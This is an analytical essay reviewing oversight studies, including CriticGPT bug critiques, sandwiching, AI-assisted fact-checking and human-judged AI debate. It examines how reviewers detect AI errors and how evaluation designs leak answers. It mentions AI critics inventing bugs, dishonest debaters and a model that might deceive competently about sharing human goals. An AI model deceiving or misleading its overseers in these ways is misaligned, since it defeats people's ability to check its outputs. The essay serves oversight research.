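The researchers evaluated critiques on code with inserted bugs and on code with naturally occurring bugs. A person had already noticed each natural bug while rating ChatGPT's answers, and that person's comment served as the reference description. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier for people to find.

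### What the results support

On inserted bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' critiques more than 80% of the time. The table gives the results for natural bugs.

| Comparison | How often graders preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
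| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but they would still exclude 50%.

The study's finding that AI critics catch more planted bugs than contractors do is well supported. Graders need the reference description to score whether a critique caught the planted bug, and they agreed on this question more than on any other. Contractors also tried to choose bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for the AI. However, CriticGPT had trained on bugs planted in the same way, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. Its lead over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, so the results on planted bugs may overstate how much the training helps with ordinary code.

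The overall preferences are harder to interpret. OpenAI announced that people who had help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". In about 60% of comparisons, a second contractor preferred the assisted critique. That contractor had read the reference description of the bug, so the figure measures which critique looks better to someone who knows the bug, not how often a reviewer with CriticGPT reaches the right verdict.

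The assisted contractors provide better evidence about reviewers who do not know the bug. They received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they must have rejected some false comments while keeping most of the true ones. But keeping a comment required no action, so a contractor who deleted the easily disproved comments and left the rest unchecked would produce the same pattern. Contractors working alone reported the fewest invented problems, and OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes make mistakes after reading a critic's false claims.

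The false claims can be hard to recognise. In one published example, CriticGPT warned that a short encryption program imported a library under a name that might clash with an older, insecure one, and that the program discarded a tag needed to detect altered messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on the program is an invented bug, but do not identify it. A reviewer would need to know the library to work out which warning to ignore.

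### From naming a bug to fixing it

Suppose a critic comments on 100 programs, each with one bug. It names the real bug in 80 programs and a false one in the other 20. Graders who have the reference descriptions of the bugs credit it with 80 catches.

Now suppose that reviewers without the descriptions accept 70% of the 80 true comments and half of the 20 false ones. They fix 56 bugs and make 10 wrong changes. If they accepted every comment, they would fix all 80 bugs but also make 20 wrong changes.

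A critic that names fewer bugs can be more useful. In this made-up comparison, critic B names fewer bugs than critic A, but it explains its true comments more clearly and its false comments are easier to disprove.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs named | 80 | 70 |
| False bugs named | 20 | 30 |
| True comments that reviewers accept | 70% | 90% |
| False comments that reviewers accept | 50% | 20% |
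| Bugs fixed | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong changes | 10 | 6 |

Graders who know the bugs and count how many each critic catches would choose critic A, but reviewers would do better with critic B. The example leaves out bugs that reviewers find on their own. To measure the benefit of either critic, researchers would also need to know how many bugs the same reviewers fix without a critic.

A critic can also catch more bugs by making more comments. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. They therefore asked graders about invented problems too. The reference description helps little with that question because it identifies only one real bug, not whether the critic's other claims are true. A reviewer who might act on a false comment needs to know both how often a critic catches bugs and how often it invents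 them, but graders agreed less about invented problems than about whether a critique named the known bug.

### Why the researchers used reference bugs

McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not simply collecting ratings of critiques on unmodified code:

- Style affects which critique people prefer, so preferences may overstate how good a critic is.
- Contractors may struggle to check obscure claims.
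- Contractors may not notice important problems that a critique misses.
- Many answers contain no severe bug, so critiques of them teach the critic little.

There are good reasons to plant bugs in training data. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no reference bug.

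The second and third reasons also describe the difficulty a critic is supposed to help with. A reviewer in deployment will meet obscure claims and will not know what the critique has missed. Giving graders the reference description produces cleaner ratings because it removes this difficulty. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting bugs and using descriptions of them to score critiques, while measuring the critic's usefulness with other people who have not seen the descriptions.

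An appendix reports that pairs of graders often disagreed about which critique was better when they compared critiques of low-rated ChatGPT code without a reference description. They agreed significantly more often on code with inserted bugs, where they had one. The description probably helped, but the ChatGPT code hadn't been selected for having a clearly described bug, so its problems may also have been harder to identify. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the graders were more accurate, since reading the same description gives them a reason to agree. The low agreement without a description suggests that reviewers in deployment would often disagree about which critique to trust.

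### Contractors without a reference description

The same study includes two smaller tests in which contractors had no description of the error. In the first, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

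Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the result suggests CriticGPT can be useful beyond programming. But there was no ground truth, so the contractors may have found real errors that the first person missed, or the critiques may have persuaded them that good answers were bad. The comparison also favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

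The second test did have a ground truth. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one passed a set of automated tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. The critiques had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

This is the study's most direct test of whether critiques help uninformed people reach correct verdicts, and the researchers call the results "broadly negative". The critic was at a disadvantage because it was an early version, it wrote only one critique per solution, and the researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart. But the contractors knew that exactly one solution in each pair was correct, which a reviewer would not know. The task differed too much from the main evaluation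 to show how much of CriticGPT's success there depended on the reference descriptions. The results do show that a critic can do well with informed graders even though an earlier version of it failed to help uninformed judges on harder code.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff tested this with short passages about unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

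People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the increase tended to be larger for less likely outcomes. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, people told of a British victory gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a 5.78, while those told of a Gurkha victory gave it a 4.11.

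In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated how much they would have known. In a third, people overestimated the knowledge of others who had not been told the outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

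Hindsight bias could affect critique grading in a similar way. Suppose a critic says of the altered list function, "multiplying the list here may have unintended effects". A grader who knows that all the lists are really one list may take this as a clear description of the bug, while a reviewer who does not know may dismiss it as vague. The grader may also overrate how much the comment would help someone else, as people did in Fischhoff's third experiment.

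McAleese and colleagues did not measure how knowing the error affected the grades. To do so, they would have needed two randomly assigned groups to grade the same critiques, with only one group seeing the reference descriptions. If knowing the error makes graders equally generous to human and AI critiques, it may not change which they prefer. But the grades would still overstate how useful both kinds of critique are to a reviewer who doesn't know the error.

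### Searching for the flaw first

In an earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did not tell the people who used the critiques about the known flaw. They asked participants to find as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles, and chose longer passages so that any effect of the assistance would be easier to see. Some participants worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. A model had written some of the summaries and people had written the rest, including one set in which the writers had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect.

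People with assistance found about 50% more faults. On summaries written by the model, they reported at least one fault in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working alone. However, they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Saunders and colleagues recognised that some people might be accepting false critiques, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the intended flaw, then check whether other people had found it and whether each critique was valid.

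| Misleading summaries | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The writers who knew the flaw did the scoring, and the people searching for it had to recognise a true critique without their help. The rise from 27% to 45% is therefore better evidence that critiques help uninformed people than informed graders' preferences would be. The writers could still have been too generous in deciding whether a vague critique covered their flaw, but they scored both conditions.

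The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but people with assistance submitted more critiques. The figures in the table imply that they submitted about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary, compared with 0.23 for those without assistance. The extra invalid critiques had no consequences for the participants, who did not have to correct the summaries. Participants knew that their task was to find faults, whereas a reviewer in ordinary use must also recognise when there is nothing to fix.

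### Annotated errors for scoring

Saunders and colleagues could score the search for flaws because the person who wrote each flaw was available. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of long solutions that other researchers can use in similar experiments. The subjects include medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Most of the flawed solutions come with the error's location or an explanation of it.

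The errors in the medical collection arose naturally in GPT-4's answers. Clinicians assessed these answers without seeing the answer key, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the answer in the key, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. In the science collection, experts planted the errors, trying to write flawed solutions that would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

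The collections can be used to score judges separately on whether they correctly classify a solution as correct or flawed and on whether they identify the actual error. An AI model decides the second score by comparing the judge's description of the error with the expert's. The expert's description is used only after the judge has answered, so it does not leak to the judge.

Judges can score much higher on verdicts than on identifying errors. When human experts judged arguments about whether a program worked, they classified 92.2% correctly, but their descriptions of the errors in flawed arguments matched the reference only 59.6% of the time. On the medical questions, a clinician scored 57.7% and 34.4% on the same two measures. Some mismatches may occur because experts describe the same error differently, but a judge can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, which would be counted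 as correct if only verdicts were scored.

Recchia and colleagues also gave an AI model the correct solution together with the flawed one and asked it to find the first error. The model agreed with the reference on 92.6% of the mathematics and related problems and 73.8% of the science problems. The researchers compared these results with those of models that saw only the flawed solution, and concluded that models miss some errors they can find when they have the correct information.

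The medical collection also includes an accidental test of a smaller leak. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told clinicians that GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other nine clinicians, who split the questions between them, showed no significant change. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, and the later questions may have been easier, so this is only weak evidence that the warning helped.

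### Developers reviewing real and altered code

In some recent studies, developers judge AI reviews of code at their own company. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight expert developers assessed AI-written reviews and gave positive, negative and neutral feedback. They found some reviews irrelevant or completely incorrect, for example because they named the wrong variable types. Experts can therefore recognise some false comments without a reference description, but a survey of their opinions cannot show how many false comments they believed.

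*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools with developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One tool presented an AI review at the start, while the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They were concerned about false alarms. Their preference is useful for designing a tool, but it does not show whether the tool helped them find more bugs.

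A controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) comes closer to measuring this. The researchers planted issues in code and asked 29 developers to review it with no AI review, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that correctly identified every planted issue. They presented this last review, which resembles an oracle explanation, as AI-written. The developers did not know which issues the researchers had planted, so they had to decide for themselves what to believe.

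The ChatGPT review did not help developers find more high-severity issues than they found alone. With 29 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may write better reviews. In both conditions with a review, developers mostly focused on the code it mentioned, so they may have paid less attention to bugs it missed than they would have without any help.

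## What does a reviewer add once the assistant has stated its verdict?

A critique leaves the final judgement to the reviewer, but many assistants also state a verdict and give their reasons. Showing raters the verdict is not a leak if users will see it too and it will be right equally often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer in deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, so users often will see the verdict. But if the assistant is right on 90% of the study's questions and only 60% of the questions users bring to it, people who accept every verdict will be right 90% of the time in the study and 60% of the time at work.

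Even then, people may do better just by accepting the verdict, and researchers may wrongly credit the explanation or the conversation. This could have happened in Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals. To rule it out, researchers need to know how well people could do with the verdict alone.

### The deference baseline

One simple strategy for a reviewer is to answer the question if they know the answer and otherwise accept the AI's. The deference baseline is the accuracy this strategy produces.

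Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that a reviewer knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Working alone, the reviewer scores

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60.

Now suppose that the AI is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who defers instead of guessing scores

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80.

The pair's 80% beats both the reviewer's 60% and the AI's 75%, although the reviewer never evaluated the AI's reasoning.

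This calculation assumes independence, meaning that the AI is equally accurate on the questions the reviewer knows and the ones they don't. A more general formula does without that assumption. The strategy always succeeds when the AI is right, because the reviewer either knows the same answer or accepts it. When the AI is wrong, it succeeds only if the reviewer knows better. So

baseline = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*<sub>w</sub>,

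where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *k*<sub>w</sub> is the share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer knows the right answer. With independence, *k*<sub>w</sub> is 20% and the baseline is again 80%. If the reviewer knows only easy answers that the AI also gets right, *k*<sub>w</sub> is zero and the baseline falls to 75%. If everything the reviewer knows happens to fall among the AI's errors, the baseline rises to 95%.

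The strategy also requires reviewers to recognise what they know. If the reviewer in the example trusts a hunch on another 10% of the questions, and half of those hunches are wrong, the score drops from 80% to 77.5%.

The pair's advantage over the AI is (1 − *p*) × *k*<sub>w</sub>, which shrinks as the AI improves and as questions become harder for people. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewer knows the answer to 20% of its errors, the reviewer adds 0.4 percentage points. A good result from this strategy is therefore little reason to expect good oversight of a stronger system. The deference baseline shows what people could achieve without examining the AI's reasoning at all, whereas Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker shows the most they could achieve with the available information.

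### Exam questions with an unreliable assistant

In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer four-option questions by chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialised knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. The model had the full story, but participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read it.

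| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model clearly outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Participants said it helped to ask for specific facts before the whole question, to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. The averages leave out one participant per task whose unaided score was far higher than the others' (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusion fits the sandwiching design, but it also made it harder to observe cases where the model adds nothing.

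Deference could account for much of the MMLU result. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so people who score 57.2% alone know roughly 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's direct answer to every other question, and its errors were independent of what they knew, they would score about 76%. With the model's help, they scored 75.4%. The close match may be a coincidence, because independence is doubtful. If people and the model tended to find the same questions hard, the estimate would be lower, and some of the gain would need another explanation. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat less than people achieved.

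Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This is their main evidence that prior knowledge and deference contributed to the MMLU result. But people may have asked more when a question was hard, so the pattern does not show that asking was useless.

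On QuALITY, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. This was a real check, which they could make because they had a source other than the model.

### Questions that reviewers could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. Each of 192 online participants received four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then revised their probabilities. The researchers had taught them the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants recommended.

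Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, which was still significantly below the model's own 75%. People who score 55% on two-option questions know about 10% of the answers and guess the rest. If they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, they would score 77.5%, assuming that what they know is independent of what the model gets right. Participants would probably have done better with this strategy than by questioning the model and forming their own view.

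When the model's direct answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. The overall figure implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was. The 72 successes might seem to show people catching the model's errors, but Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found several explanations:

- In 20 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so participants could succeed by believing it.
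- In 12 cases, the success had little to do with the conversation. For example, four participants had apparently entered the opposite of the answer they intended.
- In 40 cases, participants drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by combining what they learned, or did both.

Participants showed clear signs of evaluating the model in about a fifth of the cases where its direct answer was wrong. Their main technique, looking for contradictions, would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

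Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before they began, a setup similar to a one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs a further test.

### Conversation and one-way advice

More recent evidence suggests that people can gain more from a conversation with an AI than they would by deferring to it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people who worked on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People averaged 55.5% alone. The weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 39%, yet working with it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People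 also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

Accepting a wrong answer cannot produce such a gain. However, a model that fails when asked directly may give the right answer when someone asks differently, as GPT-3.5 did in 20 of the conversations that Recchia and colleagues read. The gain shows that people can get better answers from a model by talking to it, but not necessarily that they can tell when it is wrong.

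Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. On average, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but almost all of the gain came from accepting correct advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. People with the AI would have gained about three to five times as much if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

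### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Conversation is only one way to check an answer. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues let reviewers consult outside sources. They recruited 106 freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, in the same four subjects. For each question, a participant

1. gave a probability for each of the two answers;
2. read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and gave new probabilities;
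3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to check its answer.

Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. The AI's answer and argument therefore seem to have added almost nothing to what people could find for themselves.

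The deference baseline suggests that GPT-4's answer could have raised scores a lot. People who score 73% after research know about 46% of the answers. If they accepted GPT-4's answer to the rest, and its errors were independent of what they knew, they would score about 86%. Participants who saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research scored far lower. They may have relied on it instead of learning things they would otherwise have found. But the comparison group was tiny, its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

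Participants gave GPT-4's answer a higher probability after reading it, and a higher one still after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did respond to the truth to some extent. But across many wrong answers, good use of informative evidence should lower confidence on average, even though any single search can mislead a careful person.

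Two biases could produce this pattern. Automation bias is a tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it, as when a reviewer accepts a verdict without checking it. Confirmation bias, which Kim and colleagues suspected in their study of image classifiers, is more general because the favoured belief can come from any source. A reviewer shows it by checking the verdict but counting every supporting detail and treating a lack of contrary evidence as agreement. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

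Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, but their experiment cannot fully separate that bias from the difficulty of finding contrary evidence, because everyone in the randomised comparison saw GPT-4's answer first. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among participants who were paid $15 for each correct answer.

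Hiding the AI's answer from raters might prevent this, but researchers would then learn little about reviewers who will see the answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing raters the answer first and then testing whether an oversight aid still works. They add that reviewers may be biased even if nobody shows them the answer. Someone asked to check whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about sharing human goals can guess that it claims to share them, and may already be inclined to believe it.

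### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

An assistant can also do the research and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this approach with several others in their fact-checking study. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim in a sentence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that reached it.

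Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people were right 75.1% of the time, so people could have raised their accuracy by more than 12 percentage points just by accepting every verdict. The 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower were a more demanding test. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and people who accepted every verdict would have done worse than people working alone.

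Ten separate groups rated these sentences. One worked unaided, and eight saw different selections from the AI's search results, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table compares three of the groups. The last figure in the bottom row is approximate because it is calculated from the others.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
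|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | 45% |

Jain and colleagues found that search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused over-reliance, where raters accepted wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged better alone. The study measured over-reliance as a drop below unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong.

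A verdict shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the fall was not statistically significant. The AI's reasoning may therefore have made its wrong verdicts more convincing, although the researchers do not report testing that difference directly. Raters who saw the two opposing outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters.

If a guess is right half the time, people who are right on 61.5% of the AI's errors know the answer to about 23% of them. The deference baseline is then 0.605 + 0.395 × 0.23, or about 70%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts scored almost exactly that, while those who saw only search results and evidence scored over three points higher. The comparison is rough, because raters had more than two ratings to choose from and may not have guessed right half the time. But it suggests that raters given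 only the evidence did more than combine their own knowledge with deference to the AI.

A different choice of sentences could have reversed the ranking. In the table, reasoning and verdicts add about 15 points when the AI is right and subtract about 16 when it is wrong. If the same effects held on sentences where the AI was right 95% of the time, the net gain would be about 13 points, compared with about 8 for evidence alone. Researchers who looked only at overall accuracy on such sentences would choose to show reasoning and verdicts, even though these make people worse at catching the AI's errors.

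*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split on 122 items where an AI had low confidence. Assistance that showed people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers carried less risk of over-reliance, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was 25.1 points lower than when they were shown its answers.

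Reviewers seem to add more when they can check a verdict quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether court cases meet legal requirements. Compared with unaided reviewers, people using the assistant consistently gained more accuracy than the assistant did alone. The researchers recommend such assistants for tasks where checking an answer is faster than producing one, and they expect precise citations to help.

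### Dividing the work between people and the AI

Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the majority vote of several human raters. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when raters were unaided and 91.3% when they saw search results and evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People decided only 15% of the sentences, so the 91.3% mostly reflects the AI's accuracy on the rest. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), research has found that such combinations are limited mainly by how cases are divided and what assistance people get, rather than by how accurate people are.

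The 91.3% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same labels they used for scoring. Nobody would have those labels in deployment, so a user would have to set the threshold on earlier sentences, and it might not work as well on new ones. A range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so any overestimate is probably small.

Practice is a bigger problem for the comparison between 89.3% and 91.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to earlier participants, so some of the two-point gain may be due to experience.

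A further round with more practised raters supports this suspicion. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and search results with evidence no longer improved it significantly. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence. Adding human ratings to the AI's still helped, but giving the raters an assistant made almost no difference. A study of beginners may therefore overstate how much an assistant would help experienced staff.

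All of these figures depend on the reference labels. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority decided its label. The researchers discarded a sentence if any of the three thought it did not need checking. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

Because the labels come from trained people, the study covers only claims that such people can check. If the labellers missed an error and a rater caught it, the study would mark the rater wrong. A few bad labels could matter when two systems differ by only two points. Jain and colleagues expect reliable labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve.

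## What do debate experiments tell the judge that a real judge would not know?

Someone reviewing a single AI's verdict has to notice what the AI left out without help. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which argues for the opposing answer. Michael and colleagues explain that this should reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw two opposing AI outputs did no better than people working alone, but neither output was written in reply to the other.

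To test debate, researchers need debaters who can find out the answer and a judge who cannot. The best-known experiments create this gap by hiding a text from the judge.

### A story that only the debaters can read

In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played every role.

1. The researchers took a question about a science-fiction story from the QuALITY collection. They kept two of its four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor.
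2. Two debaters read the story, which averaged about 27,700 characters. The judge saw only the question and the two answers, and gave a probability for each.
3. Each debater received one answer to defend and wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted passages that came word for word from the story.
4. The judge commented, revised the probabilities, and either asked for another round or ended the debate.
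5. Once the debate was over, everyone saw the correct answer.

The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% scored −1, while one who reached 90% after continuing twice scored about −0.25. The penalty discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story. On average, human debaters revealed 3.5% of it.

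The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser was equally likely to have to defend the right or the wrong answer, and could write twice as much per round as a debater.

The researchers prevented some of the ways the judge could have learned the answer. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready. Nobody judged two questions about the same story. But the researchers let judges learn the correct answer after each debate so that they would improve quickly.

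Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. The human judges received no feedback after their initial training. The researchers selected them for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, so the selection did not depend on the known answers. The researchers also measured how well people and models answered when given only the question and the two answers.

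| Debaters and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues had no unaided group, but in 91% of debates the judge's first probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy would probably have been close to 50%. They added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the project, so their comparisons are less reliable than those of a randomised experiment. The models in both studies are now old, so the figures for AI debaters and judges are mainly of historical interest.

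The large gain over unaided judges is unsurprising. They know nothing about the story, so almost any honest source of facts from it would help. The comparison with consultancy is more informative, because a consultant has also read the story and gives the judge facts from it. How far the result of this comparison applies to deployment depends on four features of the experiment.

### Verified quotations

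Without a quotation check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. In their tests, AI judges were least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when debaters could argue and quote, and most accurate when debaters could only quote. Free argument mostly helped the side with the wrong answer. Some AI judges also believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, although they were told to trust only verified ones.

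In deployment, a program could often check whether a sentence appears in a contract, a medical record or a file of code without anyone knowing the answer to the judge's question. The check is therefore part of the aid, not an answer leak.

Quote verification helps the judge less in deployment than in the experiment. A story defines its own plot, so a verified quotation from it is true. A real document can contain errors, and a debater can quote an accurate sentence out of context. Khan and colleagues note that some knowledge, such as what a model has absorbed in training, has no convenient source to quote, and they suggest that debates about mathematics or physics might need simulations or experimental data.

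*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a check that needs no quotation. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts, and compares one of its *J* requirements, chosen at random, with fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least 1/*J*. If exactly one requirement is violated and the organiser draws *n* times independently, the schedule passes every check with probability

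(1 − 1/*J*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 20 requirements and ten draws, this is about 60%. So a judge can have a check available in deployment and still miss most faults unless they repeat it many times.

### Two answers, one of them true

The researchers in both hidden-text studies put the correct answer on a shortlist of two and also left out questions on which careful readers disagreed. Michael and colleagues told judges how the questions had been written and asked them to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so a judge could reason about what the writer probably had in mind. A user's own question, by contrast, may be ambiguous or based on a mistake, and the right way to read it depends on why the user is asking.

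In deployment, a judge generally cannot be sure that any of the answers offered is correct. Suppose a judge chooses correctly 88% of the time when one of two answers is correct, but both answers are wrong for 20% of real questions. If the judge must still choose one, accuracy falls to 0.80 × 88%, or about 70%. A judge who may reject both answers could do better, but only by recognising when both are wrong, and the hidden-text experiments do not test that skill.

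Giving the judge two options leaks nothing when they are a claim and its denial, because the judge already knows that one of them must be true. For example, a program either meets its specification or does not. The same holds for any experiment that asks whether one proposed answer is right.

### Assigned sides

In deployment, a developer can always instruct a second model to oppose the first model's answer, whatever it is, but no researcher makes a model defend an answer it would otherwise have rejected. Falsehoods assigned this way may be unusually easy to detect, especially when the model's training has encouraged honesty.

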